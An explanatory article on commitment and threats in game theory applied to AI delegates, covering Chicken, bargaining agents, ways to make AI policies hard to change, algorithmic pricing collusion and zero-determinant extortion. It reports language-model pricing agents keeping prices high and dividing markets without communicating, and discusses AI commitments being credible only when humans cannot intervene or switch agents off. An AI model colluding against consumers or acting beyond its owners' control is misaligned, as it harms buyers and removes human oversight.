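# Fixed AI policies as credible commitments and threats

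## What a commitment is and when a fixed policy pays

In game theory and the study of bargaining, a commitment is an act by which a party binds itself to a course of action, so that it cannot back out or would lose something by doing so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems deal with one another, uses the word in this sense and calls a commitment credible when others believe that the party will follow through. Economists have studied commitments since the 1950s, mostly those made by firms, unions and governments. Software has added a new kind of case, in which a program follows a hard-to-modify policy and the people or programs on the other side may know it. A hard-to-modify policy is a rule that its holder, or the holder's owner, cannot change quickly once others have begun to respond to it. The program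 is usually a delegate, which means that it acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose interest is at stake.

Someone deciding alone gains nothing by giving up options, because they can ignore any they don't want. Giving up options can help against an opponent, who acts on a guess about which ones the other side will use. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described this as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

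### Two games

The simplest illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers, Row and Column, drive straight at each other, and each can yield or hold. The table lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column yields | Column holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row holds** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, since either player could switch to holding and get 4 instead of 3. In one equilibrium Row holds and Column yields, in another they do the reverse, and in a third both choose at random. Against an opponent who holds with probability p, yielding earns 3 − 2p on average and holding earns 4 − 4p. These are equal when p is one half, so in the third equilibrium each player tosses a coin to decide. Each then averages 2, and they crash a quarter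 of the time.

The payoffs in the table don't determine which equilibrium will occur. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) analyses a game similar to Chicken, in which two people may claim the same asset and lose something if they fight over it. A shared custom about who owns what can determine the outcome, because a player who expects the other to claim the asset does best to defer. Without a custom, the players may randomise, and the fighting then wipes out the asset's entire expected value.

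Commitment settles the game without a custom. Suppose Row has removed the option of yielding, and Column learns this before choosing. Only the bottom row of the table is left, where Column gets 0 by holding and 1 by yielding. Column therefore yields, and Row gets 4 without having become stronger or less concerned about a crash. If Column believed that Row could still yield, Column might hold, expecting Row to take 1 rather than 0 at the last moment. So the commitment has to be convincing, and Column has to learn of it before choosing and still be able to yield. If both have removed the option of yielding, both get 0, and the wish to commit first can lead to a commitment race.

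In the prisoner's dilemma a fixed choice does no good at all. Each player can cooperate or defect.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Binding Row to defect changes nothing, and if Row is bound to cooperate, Column defects and Row gets 0. Row does better if Column moves first and Row is bound to copy Column's move. Column then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Without the binding, Row would answer cooperation with defection to get 5, and Column, foreseeing this, would defect. If both must move at the same time, copying is impossible, and Schelling concludes that both would need enforceable promises (programs that can read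 each other's code offer another way).

People often manage without any binding device because they expect to meet again. In an example of Myerson's, with somewhat different payoffs, betraying a partner gains a player 20 today, but the pair will play a second game tomorrow that can settle into a friendly or a hostile pattern. If betrayal leads to the hostile pattern, the betrayer loses 30, so cooperating today is in each player's own interest. This works only if the players will meet again and can recognise each other when they do. Hammond and colleagues expect software agents to enjoy little trust by default, partly because their owners can run them remotely and create or delete them at will. Binding devices are more in demand where reputation is weak.

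### Threats, promises and bargaining agents

A commitment to hold course in Chicken is a commitment to one act, whatever the other side does. A threat is a commitment to respond with harm if the other side refuses a demand. A promise also commits its maker to a response, but one the other side wants. Schelling distinguishes the two by who can cancel the commitment. The recipient of a promise may waive it, but the target of a threat would do so at once, so the threatener has to be bound to a third party or by circumstances.

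Some threats are credible without a commitment. A firm that says it will match a rival's price cut may be reporting what it would want to do anyway. Credibility is harder when carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener too. Suppose a threatener demands 3 from a target and threatens damage of 5, which would leave the threatener 1 worse off to inflict. If the target refuses, the threatener can walk away with 0 or inflict the damage and end at −1, so walking away is better. The target can work this out beforehand, and so refuses. If the threatener is instead bound to carry out the threat, the target compares losing 3 with losing 5 and gives in. The threatener gains 3 and never has to inflict the damage. "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment," as Schelling observed. Unlike a threat, a promise burdens its maker when it works, because it then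 has to be carried out. Extortion often needs both a threat and a promise. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until money arrives, becomes more effective, Hammond and colleagues note, if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment.

People who want to be believed stake their reputation, sign contracts with outsiders, or seem too angry to care about the consequences. Schelling adds that a threat should leave as little room for judgement as possible. Once a threat has failed, both sides want a way out, and a target who sees a loophole will expect the threatener to use it. The terms must therefore depend on visible acts, even arbitrary ones, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. Computer code suits this requirement because a programmer can specify the trigger exactly, but that exactness also means the program will carry out the threat when the trigger is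 met by accident.

In Schelling's best-known example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both figures. The buyer achieves little by saying "not a dollar more", but he could make an enforceable bet with an outsider under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet can fail in two ways. If the seller would accept nothing under $17,000, it prevents a sale that would have left the two of them $3,000 better off in total. The seller may also offer the outsider a modest sum to cancel the bet, in which case he bargains with the outsider instead of the buyer.

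Using an agent to bargain can commit a buyer just as the bet does. The agent may represent a company whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Or the principal may send a messenger so far away that no new instructions could reach him before the deadline. In both cases the other side can see that the agent's instructions are hard to change, which strengthens the position of a principal who would have given way in person. Schelling also describes agents who are useful because they have their own motives. An insurance company's threat to sue is more convincing than a private motorist's because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents. A principal could also hire an agent whose pay depends on carrying out a threat and who bears none of the further costs.

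An AI delegate closely fits the description, but it has the same weakness as the bet, because an outsider may be able to cancel the commitment. Here the outsider is the owner of the buyer's program, if the seller can telephone the owner and the owner can change the program's limit. Hammond and colleagues draw the uncomfortable inference that commitments made through AI systems may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over more control.

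### How far the advantage of moving first extends

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, give a result that applies beyond Chicken. They turn a two-player game into one with a leader, who commits to a strategy, and a follower, who always makes a best reply. They prove that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as the same player's payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the original game. The same holds for its correlated equilibria, in which a common signal such as a traffic light coordinates the players. Much of the intuition is that a leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played anyway.

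The theorem compares leading with moving at the same time, so it doesn't show whether leading beats following. "At least as high" also allows for no gain. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a leader who can commit only to a choice, and not to a rule, still gets 1. The theorem also counts random strategies among those a leader can commit to. If the opponent can see a program's strategy in rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock loses every time, but one that picks each move at random with equal probability does no worse than if its strategy were hidden.

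A more serious limit is that even slight error in what the follower sees can eliminate the leader's advantage, as Bagwell (1995) showed in *Commitment and observability in games*. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, illustrate the reasoning with a small market game. The leader chooses a large or a moderate quantity, and the follower either gives way or stands firm. A follower who sees the large quantity earns 2.40 by giving way and 0.80 by standing firm, so it gives way, and the leader earns 4.80. When neither sees the other's choice, the moderate quantity is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The leader therefore chooses it, the follower stands firm, and the leader earns 3.20.

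Now suppose the follower's information is wrong one time in a hundred, and both players are certain that the leader will choose the large quantity. A follower who receives a report of the moderate quantity will assume the report is wrong and give way anyway. But if the follower always gives way, the leader does better to choose the moderate quantity and get 6.40, so the players' expectation can't hold in equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which nobody randomises is that of the blind game, where the leader gets 3.20.

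The noise weakens commitment less in Chicken. Row holding while the other player yields is already an equilibrium when both choose without seeing the other's move, and it remains one with the noise. The reverse equilibrium also remains, so Row is no longer guaranteed the outcome it prefers. Promises are also more vulnerable than threats. Someone who has promised to copy cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and is sure that the other player will cooperate, would gain by secretly replacing the promise with a rule of defecting. A successful threat never has to be carried out, so its maker has no similar reason to replace it.

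van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out random strategies. The game has another equilibrium, which stays close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. In the market game with one per cent error, the leader chooses the large quantity 99 per cent of the time. The follower gives way whenever the report says "large", and gives way about half the time even when it says "moderate". That is just enough resistance to keep the leader from cheating.

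Huck and Müller tested the game on students in Berlin, with twenty leaders and twenty followers at each error rate and a new partner in each of five rounds. With one per cent error, 13 of the 20 leaders chose the large quantity in the first round and 19 did in the last. With ten per cent error, the number rose from 7 to 14. Practice thus moved play towards the outcome that van Damme and Hurkens defend and away from Bagwell's. These were people playing for small sums, and an AI system that reasons more strictly might behave differently. *The Fragility of Commitment* gives some support for this concern. It argues that in many standard games a small cost of observing the leader eliminates the value of commitment among fully rational players, and that the value returns when the players are imperfectly rational.

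### Ways in which an AI policy can be hard to change

Anyone who relies on an AI system's fixed policy, or gives in to it, needs to know which program is running, what it will do in the case at hand, and whether somebody can still replace it or switch it off. Methods of fixing a policy differ in how well they let people find this out.

A developer can freeze a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that largely determine its responses, and an outsider can in principle check that they haven't changed. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that shield a computation even from the machine's owner. Such hardware can issue cryptographic proof that specific code is running inside it, along with a fingerprint (a hash) of the model. However, researchers have extracted secrets from these environments by observing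 timing and patterns of memory access. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show how the model will behave, so the outsider has to test it on many inputs. The proof should cover any instructions given to the model as text, because the owner could otherwise use new ones to change its behavior after the test. Even then, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a user can escape a commitment built into an agent's weights by shutting the agent down.

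**Slow retraining** leaves the owner free to change the policy but unable to do so before the negotiation ends, like the company whose board will not meet for months. An outsider could estimate the delay from how long earlier updates took and how much computing power the owner has. Cryptographic "proofs of learning", which Hammond and colleagues list among the tools for monitoring AI developers, also give evidence that a model came out of a particular training run. None of this rules out a second model that is already trained and ready to use. Delay is probably the weakest of the bonds, because an owner can quickly rewrite the instructions that a model receives in use.

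An AI system with access to its own code could modify itself to remove the option of conceding, which no human negotiator can do so literally. The other party would want to read the code before and after the change, and to know that the system can't reverse the edit or hand over to an unedited copy. Reading the code is feasible for a short program, but one can't read a large model's intentions from its weights. There is substantial theory on mutual inspection of code, but Hammond and colleagues report that it has yet to find practical applications. Copies are the harder problem, because inspecting one machine doesn't show what is stored on another.

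A principal that expects to replace its delegate but wants the policy to continue can publish the instructions that every later version must follow. This resembles hiring an agent to carry out a threat. Outsiders can read the text and check whether it has changed, but they must test each new version to see whether it obeys. They must also check that the model they face is the one they tested, since Hammond and colleagues warn that those who deploy agents may claim to run one kind and run another. A "proof of inference", which ties an output to a specific model, would help with that check.

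**Deployment beyond the owner's reach.** The program is released somewhere the owner cannot recall it. The clearest existing example is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that transfers money when set conditions are met. Chan and colleagues note that the other party can verify the deployed contract, which includes checking for any clause that lets its author cancel it. Smart contracts work for payments but poorly for much else. A contract that depends on the state of a building, for example, needs a reliable digital report on the building. An AI agent running inside sealed hardware could carry out a wider range of commitments, provided that its owner cannot cut the power. Chan and colleagues observe that no intermediary can monitor an agent running on a private computer. Its owner may therefore have lost control of it but be unable to prove this to the people it deals with.

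## Pricing algorithms that commit a seller to a response

Online shops can rewrite their pricing software whenever they like, but they revise its rules far less often than the software changes prices. A rival setting its own price between revisions therefore has to take the current rule into account. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019; published in a journal in 2023) treats this as a short-run commitment to a way of responding. In the paper's model, prices rise when one seller can react faster than another, even though the sellers have no agreement.

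### Why a faster rival raises prices

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost nothing to supply. Each sells a quantity equal to 1, minus its own price, plus the other's price. If they set prices at the same time, a seller's best price against a rival charging p is (1 + p)/2. Both sellers are charging their best price only when both charge 1, and each then earns 1. Economists call this the Bertrand outcome and use it as the benchmark for competition. Each seller would earn 1.50 if both charged 1.50, but either could then earn 1.56 by cutting its price to 1.25.

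In the next case, Seller 2 can change its price at any moment, while Seller 1 must choose one price for the whole week. Seller 1 knows that if it charges p, Seller 2 will soon charge (1 + p)/2, so Seller 1 will sell 1.5 − p/2. Seller 1 earns most by charging 1.50, and Seller 2 undercuts it at 1.25. The table compares this with the Bertrand outcome and with an intermediate case, in which Seller 2 can react only halfway through the week.

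| | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both set prices together** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Seller 2 reacts halfway through** | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| **Seller 2 reacts at once** | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

If Seller 2's price stayed at 1.25, Seller 1 could raise its earnings to 1.27 by cutting its own price to about 1.13. But Seller 2's software would respond within the hour by cutting its price to 1.06, leaving Seller 1 with earnings of 1.05, less than before the cut. Seller 1 knows this, so it has no reason to cut its price.

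Brown and MacKay find the same outcome whether a program binds Seller 2 to the best-reply rule or Seller 2 is quick enough to choose a new price each time, because Seller 2 wants to undercut either way. Seller 1 is the one committed to its price, since it can't respond to the undercut until next week. Seller 1 gains from moving first, but Seller 2 gains more.

Sellers therefore have a reason to differ in speed. If both have slow software, one of them would pay up to 21 per cent of its profit for software that reacts halfway through the week. If both have the faster software, prices fall back to 1, and one would pay up to 8 per cent of its profit to become slower, even though its rival would benefit more. Software companies sell speed by subscription. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown (2021) reported that Repricer.com charged $249 a month for software that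 reacts to competitors within 90 seconds and $79 for hourly changes.

### Prices at five online retailers

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from April 2018 to October 2019. The sellers were Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. Brown and MacKay call them retailers A to E and don't identify which is which. The last two columns of the table compare prices and profits with what they would be if all five retailers set prices at the same time. These figures are estimates from a model fitted to the data.

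| Retailer | When it updates prices | Price of identical products, compared with A | Estimated effect on price | Estimated effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Within the hour | – | +4.5% | +22.0% |
| **B** | Within the hour | +6.6% | +10.1% | +6.4% |
| **C** | Daily, early morning | +9.6% | +5.1% | +11.1% |
| **D** | Weekly, early Sunday | +28% | +1.9% | +4.5% |
| **E** | Weekly, early Sunday | +33% | +1.7% | +3.8% |

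The fast retailers seem to watch the slow ones. In the three days after D changed the price of a product, A changed its own price for that product 13 per cent more often than usual, and B did so 34 per cent more often. In the model, unequal speed among the five retailers raises prices by 5.2 per cent and profits by 9.6 per cent, and consumers lose about 4 per cent of their benefit from the market.

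Nearly all of the large price gap at the slow retailers in the middle column comes from differences in demand, not speed. The fitted model allows for differences in the retailers' customers, and it implies that E would charge about 36 per cent more than A even if all five set prices at the same time. The 5.2 per cent is a simulated change, not an observed one. It depends on market shares inferred from Google searches, and on the assumptions that all five retailers have the same costs and that the faster ones always get to respond before their rivals make many sales.

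### When both sellers fix a rule

When a seller matches its rival's pricing speed, prices return to the competitive level only if both sellers choose each price afresh. If both bind themselves to rules, prices can stay high. In the example above, suppose each seller's program charges 1 plus a third of the other's price. Both programs settle at 1.50, the price a cartel would choose. A seller that abandoned its rule and picked any other price would earn less, because the other program would move its price a third as far in the same direction. These rules keep prices high without sudden punishment or any memory of past prices.

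Brown and MacKay prove that simple rules of this kind can support almost any pair of prices, including low ones, so theory doesn't guarantee high prices. They still expect them, because rules that move a seller's price in the same direction as its rival's produce high prices, and because simulated sellers that experimented with such rules mostly ended up charging more than the competitive price. They also prove that two sellers won't both program the ordinary best reply, since either could then do better by fixing a high price and letting the other undercut it.

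Salcedo (2016) reached a stronger conclusion in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*. In his model, firms commit to algorithms for a time, can discover each other's algorithms, and occasionally get to revise their own. Under certain conditions, every equilibrium brings the firms' joint profits close to a monopolist's in the long run.

*Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2026) analyses a two-price example in which two sellers move from low prices to high ones. The sellers earn 2 each if both charge the high price and 1 each if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. If the first seller's program always charges the low price, the second seller can switch to a program that matches whatever its rival charges. The switch costs it nothing for now because both prices remain low. When the first seller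 next revises its program, it can see that a low price will earn it 1 and a high price 2. It therefore raises its price and also adopts matching, so that its rival can't exploit it later.

This requires each seller to know the other's rule, but it depends more on the assumption that the rule will stay in place for a very long time. Salcedo's result holds in the limit where revisions become so rare that a seller can ignore how its rival will later respond. Lamba and Zhuk calculate that, at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, revisions would have to come about once in twenty years for a seller to give even half the weight in its decisions to the period before the next revision. They consider five revisions a year more realistic. At that rate many outcomes are possible, and monopoly prices are no longer inevitable. They can still show that at least one seller ends up with roughly a monopolist's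 profit, but only by assuming that sellers respond to the rival's current rule and disregard earlier ones.

### Speed combined with a lasting rule

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) gives one seller the advantages of software that reacts at once and a pricing rule it can't revise for many periods. The rival has no such software and tries to maximise only its profit in the current period, so it couldn't take part in a cartel that depends on patience.

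With the demand in their example, competing sellers each charge 1 and earn 0.75, while sellers in a cartel each charge 2 and earn 1. The algorithmic seller programs its software to charge 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and to undercut the rival if it charges anything else. The rival earns 0.76 if it charges 2.15. Its best alternative is to charge 1.14, which the software would undercut at 1.05. The rival would still earn 0.76, so it gains nothing by charging something else. The algorithmic seller earns 1.21, more than the 1 it would earn in a cartel.

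Undercutting is again the seller's best reply, so the seller needs the commitment only for the other half of the rule, in effect a promise not to undercut a rival that complies. Once the rival charges 2.15, a seller free to change its price would drop to about 1.38 and earn 1.44 instead of 1.21. A slow revision schedule helps by stopping the seller from breaking its promise.

These figures describe the extreme case of instant reaction and full commitment, and weaker versions of either advantage raise prices less. In simulations, the rival also ends up charging more when it doesn't understand the rule and only adjusts its price by trial and error. There is also some field evidence that speed matters. Brown and MacKay cite a 2025 study by Byrne and colleagues, which found that differences in pricing frequency raise prices. It examined a case in which a legal settlement left a petrol retailer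 unable to track and respond to rivals' prices quickly.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field study of pricing algorithms concerns software that became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they inferred adoption from prices. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations met this test.

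Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins (the gap between price and cost), so the authors predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted. They found that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had.

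Every station had to adopt, which is evidence against unequal speed as the explanation, since one fast station should then have been enough. Brown and MacKay point out two remaining explanations: the programs may have learned to collude, or the stations may have gained because both sides were bound to rules. The stations' behaviour fits learned collusion slightly better. After all of them adopted, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A rule like "1 plus a third of the other's price" would follow both cuts and rises. But an owner could also write a fixed rule that reacts only to cuts, so this pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

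A third possibility is that neighbouring stations used the same program. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they could not observe which program a station used. High prices can also arise without commitment. In the model of *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), neither firm learns the other's strategy, and each treats the other's prices as outside its influence. To identify commitment in the petrol data, a researcher would need to know how often owners rewrote their programs and whether rivals could predict the responses.

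### Language models as price setters

Most laboratory work on algorithmic collusion has used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which prices are profitable. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. A language model can start setting prices from a written instruction. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models as sellers and found that at least one kept prices above the competitive level with both two and three sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves without communicating.

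It is unclear how far these results apply to real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most experiments have identical or nearly identical programs compete, whereas real firms use different models and instructions and update them at different times. High prices in these experiments are also weak evidence of commitment, because owners can easily change a language model's instructions and rivals have no formula to read. The one-line rules in Brown and MacKay's examples are more convincing commitments, even if a language model reaches the same prices.

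### Competition law

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarises the usual legal standard, under which collusion requires an agreement. Firms that keep prices high without communicating generally act lawfully, whether people or algorithms set the prices. Using software does not protect firms that do agree. In the American Topkins case, people selling posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement.

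Cases are harder when competitors share a software supplier. Clark and Ershov report that by mid-2023, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 American lawsuits against RealPage, which makes pricing software for landlords, and a similar one against hotel operators in Las Vegas. The plaintiffs argue that competitors coordinated through the software even if they never spoke to one another. According to *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, a bill that Senator Klobuchar introduced in 2024 targets algorithms that use competitors' non-public data.

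None of this applies to a seller that reacts quickly to prices anyone can see. The closest case may be the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 suit against Amazon, in which the commission says that Amazon can detect price changes for thousands of popular products almost anywhere on the internet within hours and responds to them automatically. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that courts could treat some algorithmic coordination as a tacit agreement if an inefficient mechanism makes it possible and a court could practicably remove that mechanism. This would extend the law to some learned collusion, but it is harder to apply to the fast and slow sellers, who don't coordinate. To address such sellers, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) propose regulating when and how firms set prices instead of looking for collusion.

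Authorities could also test a program before a firm uses it, as Clark and Ershov suggest, and object if it punishes rivals' price cuts in order to keep prices high. Such a test would catch a program that starts a price war after every cut, but it could easily miss the rule that charges 1 plus a third of the rival's price, because telling that rule from an ordinary competitive response requires detailed knowledge of demand.

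## Extortion of a learning opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A fixed pricing rule can raise a rival's price even when the rival doesn't understand the rule and only adjusts by trial and error. Similarly, Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix a strategy and take most of the gains from an opponent that adapts to raise its own score. Before then, researchers had mostly studied the repeated game as a setting in which patient players learn to cooperate on equal terms.

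### A strategy that ties two scores together

Each round has the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The extortioner looks only at the previous round, so its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. Press and Dyson prove that an opponent with a longer memory gains no advantage from it.

Mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 1 per round, and a player's gain is its payoff minus 1. The extortioner wants its average gain to be three times the opponent's, which Press and Dyson call an extortion factor of 3. The gap in a round is the extortioner's gain minus three times the opponent's gain. The extortioner reaches its target if the gap averages zero over the long run.

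| Previous round | Extortioner's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Gap | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 3 | 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | 0 | 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| **Only the opponent cooperated** | 5 | 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the values in the last column, the extortioner's chance of cooperating rises or falls in proportion to the gap. If it cooperated in the previous round, the chance is 1 plus the gap divided by 26. If it defected, the chance is just the gap divided by 26. Its rate of cooperation must stay between 0 and 1, so over many rounds these changes must average zero, and therefore so must the gaps, whatever the opponent does. Dividing by any number from 13 upwards would enforce the same relation. Press and Dyson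 derived the result from a determinant that the strategy sets to zero, so they named the whole family zero-determinant strategies.

The opponent still chooses where on this line the two scores fall. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The opponent then averages 3 × 7/11, or 1.91, and the extortioner averages 3.73.

| Opponent's behaviour | Extortioner cooperates | Extortioner's score | Opponent's score |
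|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defects** | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Tosses a coin each round** | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| **Always cooperates** | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Under the three-to-one relation, the opponent can score at most 1.91, so an opponent that cares only about its own score should cooperate every time. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a factor of 5 against an opponent that made small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its score. In all ten runs they show, the opponent ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59, while the extortioner scored 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. If mutual defection gave each player more than 2.5 instead of 1, an opponent that began by always defecting would lower its score by taking a first small step towards cooperation, so it might never take that step.

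Raising the extortion factor brings diminishing returns. As the factor grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33, but the opponent's score approaches 1, which removes the opponent's reason to cooperate.

Without a commitment, the extortioner would have two reasons to change its strategy. Once the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner could earn 5 per round for a while by always defecting. And if the opponent refuses to cooperate, both earn 1 per round, and the extortioner would do better to offer fairer terms. An opponent who expects such an offer may hold out for it, and Press and Dyson compare the game at that point to an ultimatum over how to divide a sum of money. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", holding out only lowers the opponent's own score. Unlike a driver in Chicken, who has to learn of the other's commitment before choosing, an adapting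 opponent doesn't need to know about the commitment, because it learns from its own scores to comply.

### Why extortioners fail among their own kind

When two players both use the factor-3 strategy, each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero. The players eventually defect in the same round, and since neither ever cooperates after mutual defection, both earn 1 from then on. Both players also end up earning 1 when an extortioner faces tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, because tit-for-tat enforces equal scores.

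This is a serious weakness in a population where successful strategies spread. If everyone plays the factor-3 strategy except one player who always cooperates, the cooperator earns 1.91 in every match. An extortioner earns 3.73 against the cooperator but only 1 against everyone else, so in any group of more than four the cooperator has the higher average. Stewart and Plotkin report in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) that extortioners do badly except in very small populations, and that selection replaces them with generous strategies. A generous strategy also ties the two scores together, but relative to 3 instead of 1, and its user bears the larger part of any shortfall, so two generous players earn 3 each.

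Extortioners could avoid the problem by recognising one another and extorting only outsiders. Adami and Hintze, in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), expect this advantage to be short-lived, since other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition.

Extortion is more likely to succeed when the two sides adapt at different speeds. The biologists Bergstrom and Lachmann described a similar result in *The Red King Effect* (2003), which studies mutualism, where two species benefit each other but compete over how to divide the benefit. They found that the slower-evolving species is likely to get the larger share. This differs from the usual view, the Red Queen theory, that species gain by evolving quickly.

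Chicken illustrates this. With the payoffs used earlier, holding is the better choice for one species when fewer than half of the other species hold. Suppose that 60 per cent of each species hold at first. Yielding then spreads in both, but the faster species falls below half sooner. Holding is then better for the slower species, which ends up with 4 while the faster one gets 1. Slowness helps only if the other side gives way first, and that depends on the starting point. If 40 per cent of each hold at first, holding spreads in both, the faster species passes half sooner, and the slower one has to yield. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, likewise found that rewards for cooperating, unequal payoffs, or unequal numbers of partners can switch the advantage from one species to the other.

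### People against extortionate programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four fixed programs. Each point in the payoffs above was worth 10 cents. The strong extortion program enforced the same three-to-one relation as the strategy derived above, and the mild one took a smaller share. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing against a program.

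| Program | Students | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong extortion** | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| **Mild extortion** | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| **Mild generosity** | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| **Strong generosity** | 16 | 23.7 cents |

Both extortioners earned more than the students they played, as the theory requires. But the strong extortioner earned only about half of the 37.3 cents it would have earned from a fully cooperative student, and both extortioners earned less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortion and 67.7 per cent against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

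Students who refused to cooperate fully with the strong extortioner gave up money: cutting cooperation by 10 per cent lowered a student's earnings by about 1.1 cents a round and the program's payoff by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues attribute the refusals largely to a concern for fairness, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Refusing could also have been a sensible way to bargain, since the students could not know that the program's strategy was fixed.

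Alternatively, 60 rounds may have been too few for the students to discover that cooperation was profitable. Hilbe and colleagues doubt this, because cooperation rose quickly with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. However, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports a later experiment in which extortion was the more profitable strategy, and suggests that the earlier students had too little opportunity to learn.

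Later experiments studied extortion between people. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of a group could have another member replaced. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 behaved like extortioners. These 13 earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners 16.1, while the other players with this power earned 22.1. Without such power, extortion has tended to fail. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less than generous ones unless a €10 bonus made up the difference, and they did not become more cooperative when their partners retaliated. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeed at extortion only in games where it forms part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games,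 their attempts made cooperation collapse.

People may also prefer a delegate who extorts. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, subgroups elected representatives to play a game in which everyone would lose if total contributions fell short of a target. Voters favoured representatives who contributed less than their share and left the other subgroups to make up the difference.

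### No-regret learners

A more general result from computer science covers a large class of learning programs, called no-regret learners. A program's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, given the moves that the opponent actually made. In a no-regret learner, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Many standard learning algorithms have this property.

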